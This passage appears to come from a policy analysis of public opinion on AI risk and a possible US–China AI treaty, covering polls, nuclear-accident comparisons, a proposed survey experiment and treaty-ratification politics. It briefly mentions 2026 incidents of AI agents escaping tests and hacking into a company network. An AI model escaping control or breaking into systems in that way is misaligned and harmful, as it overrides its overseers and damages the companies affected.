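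People who consider AI dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect other countries to use it. A high risk score may also partly measure how important people think AI is. Jungherr and colleagues suggest both explanations and say that a survey taken at one moment can't separate them.

Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which makes associations between scales more positive. Confidence in international rules and institutions was also associated with more support for military AI, again contrary to the prediction and by the same 0.10 points. This habit might produce two unexpected results of the same size and direction, although it is unlikely to account for everything.

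Even if the result is real, a voter might accept military AI because rivals are building it and still support a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In all nine countries, people rated the system that kills without human intervention as the least appropriate of the six uses. In the United Kingdom, average support for it was below the midpoint of the scale.

Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any country, which suggests that fear of China was not behind that support. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, however, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. Russia's war in Ukraine is a more immediate concern there, so a rivalry may affect views of military technology mainly when people feel directly threatened. If so, a crisis over Taiwan would reduce support for an AI agreement more than years of news about competition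 between companies.

### Opinion during the incidents of 2026

Repeated poll questions show that public fear of AI changed less in 2026 than headlines might suggest. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 62 per cent of American voters in early October said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Sampling error could hide a change of 2 or 3 points between the two polls, but not a large one. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* reported a similar figure for a differently worded question about threats to civilisation.

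Opinions on more specific questions did change. Between the same two polls, the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49 to 57 per cent. This is evidence against the prediction that fear makes people want more powerful weapons, at least for this use. In the meantime, however, American forces had reportedly used AI to select targets in Iran, so voters may have been reacting to that more than to the news about escaped agents.

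The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar contrast when it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in February or March and again in June or July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Opinion | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% |
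| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |

The percentages are for each survey's full sample. Only the change on data centres was too large to be chance. People did not report hearing more about AI over the same period, so a general rise in attention is an unlikely cause. A data centre is a specific, local project that people can oppose for reasons that have little to do with AI itself, such as noise and electricity bills. A treaty on frontier AI would be far more remote from daily life.

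Individual opinions were moderately stable over those four months. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to others. Careless answers account for some of the instability, but these figures are still not evidence that people had made up their minds about AI by the summer.

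The interviews ended on 19 July, before the September warnings. A Reuters/Ipsos poll ended closer to those events, on 20 September. The Straits Times reports that 39 per cent of its 1,277 respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. With samples of that size, a 3-point difference could easily be chance. Sixty-nine per cent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

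In September's CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but most still wanted the United States to outpace China. When respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent put staying ahead of other countries first. Without earlier answers to the same questions, neither result shows whether the incidents strengthened the wish for safety, the wish to win, or both.

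### Stable averages and diverging parties

An average can stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. The next table shows, by party, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), and each party includes independents who lean towards it.

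| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made the technology familiar to the public, and by about the same amount in both parties. This is probably the best sign in American polling that prominence can change opinion about AI. Overall concern has stayed near that higher level for three years, but since 2023 it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 points among Republicans.

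Fear of extinction has changed less steadily. In April 2023, 46 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June (YouGov, 2025). Some of the early alarm therefore seems to have faded and then partly returned well before the incidents of 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and September 2026, concern grew from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45 and 44 per cent).

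There is less evidence from other countries. The share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 percentage points in 2023, after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). ChatGPT was spreading and prominent researchers were warning of extinction at the time, so the poll can't show which mattered more.

None of these repeated questions is about an international agreement. Growing concern among Democrats might raise their support for a treaty, but Lundgren and Tallberg's results, broken down by perceived risk, give reason to doubt this.

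### What nuclear accidents did to opinion

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have strongly affected public opinion. Polls on nuclear power go back much further than polls on AI, so they offer some evidence about how long such effects last.

In *Nuclear Power* (1994), the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap traced three decades of American polls. Most Americans had favoured building more nuclear plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Opposition grew afterwards and was still the majority view around 1990. The accident wasn't the only cause, since building costs were also rising and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl gave people another reason for alarm.

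The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 affected public opinion very differently across countries. In the United States, Gallup found 57 per cent in favour of nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later. Jan Goebel and colleagues (2015) used surveys already under way in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare people interviewed before and after the accident. Environmental worries rose significantly in Germany, probably because people feared a similar meltdown at home. These worries fell again after the German government closed its oldest reactors and decided to phase out the rest.

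The German case suggests that fear can weaken once a government appears to have dealt with the danger. If the United States responded to an AI incident with a quick domestic law, voters might feel safer and see less need for a treaty that takes another year to negotiate and ratify. Governments have sometimes reached international agreements fast enough to avoid this problem. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention that requires countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026 is similar.

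The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor accident happens in one place on one day and is plainly an accident. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network may leave no visible damage, and people may blame the company, hackers or bad luck. People who oppose nuclear power are opposing particular plants, much as others oppose particular data centres, while opposing frontier AI could mean giving up products people use every day.

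### Why polls before and after an event are not enough

If support for an AI treaty had risen by 8 points between August and October 2026, the cause might have been AI's prominence, but it might also have been the midterm campaign, growing anger at data centres, the American summit with China or a change in what the president said. Everyone in the country lived through all of these in the same period, so there is no comparison group that missed only the AI incidents.

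Opinion may also have been changing before the incidents of 2026. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. A pollster who measured opinion once before the incidents and once after could mistake a trend like this for a reaction to them. Polling over a longer period would help to separate the two, but comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Data update*.

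Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not solve the problem either, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. They would probably support limits more even if the news had no effect.

A survey already under way when news breaks gives a better comparison, as it did for Goebel and colleagues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted its summer interviews in two batches of about 650 people, one in late June and the other in July. If a major incident had happened between them, the difference between the two batches' answers would have been a fair first estimate of its effect. But the estimate would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, and it would have reflected everything about the incident, including what politicians said about it.

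### A randomised test

An experiment could change how prominent AI is for some respondents and not for others. The simplest version would randomise the order of the questions, asking half the sample about the dangers of AI before the treaty and the other half afterwards. A stronger version would give each respondent one of four short news reports, all true:

- an AI agent escaping a test and hacking into a company
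- an AI system making a scientific discovery
- China making progress in AI
- a subject unrelated to AI.

Comparing responses to the hacking report and the report of the discovery would separate the effect of fear from that of prominence, because both bring AI to mind but only the hacking report is frightening. The report on China would show whether reminding people of the rivalry affects them differently from reminding them of the danger. Everyone would then read about one treaty, either with or without inspections, and choose between it and no agreement. A question about the country's most important problems would check whether the reports had made AI more prominent.

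The three predictions imply different results. If fear raises the demand for safety, approval of the treaty should be higher after the hacking report than after the discovery. If prominence intensifies rivalry, approval should fall, especially for treaties that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. If people stop paying attention to a treaty's terms, inspections should affect approval less after any of the AI reports than after the unrelated one.

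If 1,000 people read each report, the margin of error for a difference in the effect of inspections would be about 8.8 points, too wide to detect the fall from 10 to 5 points in the earlier example. Asking each person to judge five treaties could reduce the margin to around 4 points, but a reliable answer would probably still require a larger sample.

The main difficulty is that most people have already heard a great deal about AI. In late 2026, even people who read the unrelated report would remember the autumn's news, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more reminder. It could find almost no effect even if the original news had mattered. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the experiment at times and in countries with less news coverage of AI. They could also interview the same people again a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

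Even a successful experiment would capture only part of the effect of prominence. A two-minute news report can direct attention, but it can't reproduce months of coverage in which companies, candidates and presidents tell voters what the danger means.

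## How arguments, leaders and party loyalty move support

In a real campaign over an AI treaty, voters would hear arguments from both sides for months and know which president had signed it and which party opposed it. Most surveys leave these things out. Experiments on related subjects suggest that hearing both sides lowers support for an agreement somewhat without making it unpopular. Leaders and parties could affect support more, but the evidence about their influence is mostly indirect for AI agreements.

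### Arguments about an AI arms race

In 2018, more than four years before most people had heard of ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about AI rivalry on 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while the rest read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China (with a quote from a senior National Security Council official).
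- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war (with a quote from Elon Musk).
- The race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all of humanity (with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking).

Respondents then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a person's view on military investment hardly helps predict their view on cooperation.

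*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe's chapter on the experiment, reports that the messages had little effect. The article quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent but didn't clearly raise support for cooperation. The other two articles had no clear effect on either.

Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, which is odd because both were about catastrophic war. Each article combined an argument with a speaker, so the difference could come from Musk himself or from Hawking's appeal to common humanity. It could also be chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Musk has also become a far more partisan figure since 2018, so the same article might now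 divide respondents by party.

The failure of the "stay ahead" message is perhaps more interesting, because American officials still use that argument. It may have failed because everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had just read about an arms race. People who had not been thinking about China might have reacted more strongly to it.

### Hearing both sides

In a real debate, voters hear arguments from both sides. In January 2022, researchers asked 1,000 Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted some sanctions in return for strict, verified limits on Iran's nuclear work. Respondents said whether they supported the deal, read arguments for and against it, and answered again. They were split into four groups, and each group read arguments on a different theme: the merits of the deal, American alliances, American security, or trust in Iran and the inspectors.

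Support fell in every group, by 7 points on average. Opposition rose by 3 points and "don't know" answers by 4. The theme made no measurable difference. Averaged across the groups, about 27 per cent of the deal's initial supporters changed their answer, compared with about 18 per cent of its initial opponents. Most of the supporters who changed became unsure rather than opposed, and supporters still outnumbered opponents at the end.

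Support for a deal with an adversary therefore seems easier to change than opposition to it, and a balanced debate can reduce support for a treaty even when neither side clearly wins. The group that read about trust was a partial exception, because 10 per cent of its initial opponents came to support the deal. The argument in favour described strict verification, so this result might encourage advocates of inspections for AI, although it is based on no more than about a dozen people.

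The researchers had no group that answered twice without reading anything in between, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. The same respondents also read about an American and British plan to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Only the arguments about alliances had a clear effect on support for that plan, lowering it by 4 points, and they mainly made people less sure. Half the respondents weren't following the plan at all closely, and many may not have understood it well enough to engage with the arguments. An AI treaty with China would involve an adversary, like the Iran deal, and unfamiliar technical questions, like the submarine plan, so it is unclear which result is the better guide.

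Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) of the University of Maryland, in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered voters about AI treaties in February 2024. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and judged strongly worded arguments for and against it before making a recommendation. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text.

One proposal was an international treaty on large-scale AI projects. Members would agree on rules, such as requiring that human operators can always shut a system down. An international agency would inspect projects in member countries, and members would put pressure on other countries to accept inspections too. Respondents also read that some experts feared AI could become uncontrollable and that others saw no evidence for this. In the end, 77 per cent wanted the United States to work towards the treaty, including 71 per cent of Republicans and 84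 per cent of Democrats. Majorities in both parties had found the argument against it convincing, but many more respondents had found the argument in favour convincing.

This is unusually good evidence that support for AI inspections can withstand criticism. But the proposal didn't cap training or mention China. Respondents also recommended that the government pursue a treaty, not that the Senate ratify a finished one.

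The Program for Public Consultation has asked twice about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose to fire on a target without a human decision. Support fell from 81 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent by the summer of 2025, according to its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The fall is about twice the margin of error for the difference, but the first survey covered registered voters and the second covered all adults, so the samples aren't fully comparable. Support for the domestic AI rules that both surveys asked about changed by no more than 4 points, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

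Support for the weapons treaty fell from 85 to 77 per cent among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, from 77 to 75 per cent. In 2025 Democrats and Republicans supported the treaty almost equally, even though the US government opposed such a ban.

In the 2025 survey, between 60 and 64 per cent of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, including the argument that limits on American weapons could help enemies that ignored the ban. Between 74 and 81 per cent found each argument in favour convincing. At least 34 per cent (60 + 74 − 100) must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, and these people may be the easiest for a campaign to sway.

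Everyone in the Maryland surveys read the arguments, so the surveys can't measure how much the arguments reduced support. The 2004 experiment on inspecting biological laboratories did have a comparison group, and support was 16 points lower among people who had read both sides. The Maryland surveys also presented both sides fairly, whereas in a campaign one side may have far more money, or a president to speak for it.

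### Imagining a crisis

Vivid stories might persuade people more than arguments do. Posts on online forums describe three small experiments that tested this. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded they would trust nobody. In another, participants imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Neither of these two clearly changed attitudes to international cooperation.

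These two experiments had 39 and 40 participants. If half of 40 people read a crisis scenario, the margin of error for its effect on support is about 31 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Participants' support for cooperation also started high, averaging about 6 out of 7 on some questions, so it had little room to rise.

The third experiment did find a difference. It asked 42 people from a community familiar with AI risk to estimate the chances of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century. Those who had imagined the crisis put the chance of mutual inspections at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the others, and the chance of a pause in AI development at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. But these forecasts don't measure support, because a person could expect a crisis to force the two governments into a pause without wanting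 one.

### Why a hawk's signature is worth more

Who proposes an agreement may matter as much as the arguments for it. Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could visit Beijing in 1972 without seeming weak, and political scientists have long debated whether hawks find it easier to make peace. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that a dovish president can get the same kind of agreement through the Senate as a hawkish one, but has to concede more to do so. They support this with a mathematical model and a comparison of four nuclear treaties, not with a survey.

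In the model, the president knows whether the rival will keep the treaty, but most senators don't. A politician's satisfaction with a given level of military spending is

U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the share of its resources that the politician's country spends on the military, r is the rival's share, and g is how hawkish the politician is. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's strength relative to its rival.

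Suppose both countries spend 0.20 and a treaty would cut this to 0.15. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 0.20. With invented values of g, two presidents would score the outcomes as follows.

| President | No treaty | Rival keeps the treaty | Rival breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Dove (g = 0.5) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The hawk considers a broken treaty worse than none, so would sign only if the rival was going to comply. The dove wants lower military spending anyway and prefers even a broken treaty to no treaty. If senators initially think the rival has a 50 per cent chance of complying, they can infer from a hawk's signature that it will comply, but they learn nothing from a dove's.

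A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. In return, the senator usually wants higher military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, an extra cost that Kreps and colleagues call the ratification premium. Other senators can believe the endorsement despite this deal, because the specialist would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty.

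The four treaties fit this account. Nixon and George W. Bush got theirs approved easily. Jimmy Carter offered more defence spending to win votes for the SALT II treaty and came close to a deal, but then a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, and the concessions needed to win approval became too large. Barack Obama won approval for New START after agreeing to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal.

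The Senate's voting record also suggests that arms control agreements win broader support when Republican presidents sign them. Kreps and colleagues list nine major agreements that Republican presidents signed between 1972 and 2002. Each won at least 87 votes, including at least 88 per cent of the Republicans and 96 per cent of the Democrats who voted. The Senate never voted on SALT II, which Jimmy Carter signed. Only 7 per cent of Republican senators supported the nuclear test ban that Bill Clinton signed, and about a third supported Barack Obama's New START. But in the 1960s, large majorities of Republican senators voted for treaties that Democratic presidents had signed, so part of the recent gap probably reflects growing hostility between the parties.

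The model excludes voters, partly because they pay little attention to arms control. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a survey experiment by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, found that Americans were more supportive of reconciliation with a rival when a hawkish president pursued it, partly because they had more confidence in the policy.

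Neither study is about AI. In AI policy, the hawks are the leaders who want to race ahead, and Donald Trump has usually sounded like one. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By the model's logic, a training cap signed by Trump would be better evidence that China could be trusted than the same cap signed by a president who had always wanted limits. His signature would be weaker evidence if senators thought he wanted the deal for other reasons, such as a trade concession or a successful summit.

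A president who had long favoured limits on AI might have to spend more on military AI to win support for a treaty. Some of that money could speed up the research the treaty was meant to slow down.

### How far apart the parties are

Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI less than they do about many other subjects. In an Associated Press-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of the two parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. The Los Angeles Times noted that Republicans put more weight on competing with countries such as China.

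Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the same survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. In a July report, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent agreed with neither party on AI policy. CBS News found in September that views on AI didn't closely follow partisanship.

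This makes opinion on an AI treaty hard to predict. Voters often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from politicians they trust, and many don't yet have a party position on AI to follow. If Republican and Democratic leaders took opposite sides on a treaty, today's modest gap between their voters could widen quickly.

A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September suggests where the division might appear. Politico grouped respondents by their 2024 presidential vote. The table's figures come from *Poll* (2026), an account of the results in The Blaze, a conservative outlet. The first row combines everyone who saw at least a moderate risk.

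| View | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 61% | 72% |
| AI development should pause to reduce the risks | 44% | 58% |
| AI development should continue | 40% | 28% |

Trump voters were almost evenly split on a pause, although most of them saw a serious danger. The wish to stay ahead may explain some of this. Politico found that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the American lead, as quoted by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. But Trump voters also saw somewhat less danger than Harris voters, which could account for much of the 14-point gap between the two groups on a pause. A treaty limit that also bound China would address worries about the lead, but it would not persuade people who think the danger is small.

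### Would Republicans follow Trump into a deal?

Trump probably has more room to move Republican opinion on AI than on most subjects, because many of his supporters had no firm opinion of his AI policy when polled. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, while 18 per cent disapproved and 42 per cent were unsure.

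In the same poll, 73 per cent of Republicans said they cared more about safety than innovation in AI, but only 28 per cent thought Trump did, so they hadn't copied what they saw as his priorities. If Trump signed an agreement to make AI safer, most Republicans could support it without changing their own priorities, though they would have to accept whatever it gave China.

Republicans already seem open to an AI agreement with China, since 77 per cent of those in ARI's May poll supported Trump negotiating one. ARI could have measured how much of that support came from confidence in the president by leaving out his name for half of its 750 respondents. The comparison would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to detect a large effect from naming him.

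Republican attitudes to China have also softened while Trump has pursued better relations with Beijing. In 2025, about a third of Republicans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that surveys Americans on foreign policy. By September 2026, the share had risen 10 points to its highest level since 2019. *КМГ*, a Chinese state media report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, gives these figures. The council's own summary also mentions "a growing number of Republicans" in favour of engagement.

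Republicans may have been following their president, but other explanations are possible. Democratic support for engagement had already risen by 19 points between 2024 and 2025, and Democrats were unlikely to be following Trump. The question was also about relations with China in general, and someone who wants more trade with China may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

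Trump's name could reduce Democratic support for a treaty. In *Trump and AI*, 86 per cent of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 per cent of all registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26 per cent approved (EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*). If his signature raised Republican support by 10 points and lowered Democratic support by the same amount, overall support would hardly change.

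The effect in the Senate might be more favourable. In every vote that Kreps and colleagues list, at least 83 per cent of voting Democratic senators supported the treaty, whichever party's president had signed it, so Republican votes have usually been harder to get. But the latest of those votes was in 2010, and in the model, senators may also reject a good treaty to deny the other party's president a success. A Democratic senator whose voters strongly dislike Trump might now have that incentive.

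The autumn summits have not yet produced clear evidence on whether leaders can move public support for an AI agreement. Days after the November meeting in Shenzhen, 28 per cent of Americans considered China an enemy, 32 per cent considered it unfriendly and 21 per cent considered it friendly or an ally (YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026)). Pollsters have apparently not asked since then whether people would support an AI agreement between the two countries. Trump has so far promised "joint guardrails" without saying what they would require, so Republicans have had no terms to accept or reject.
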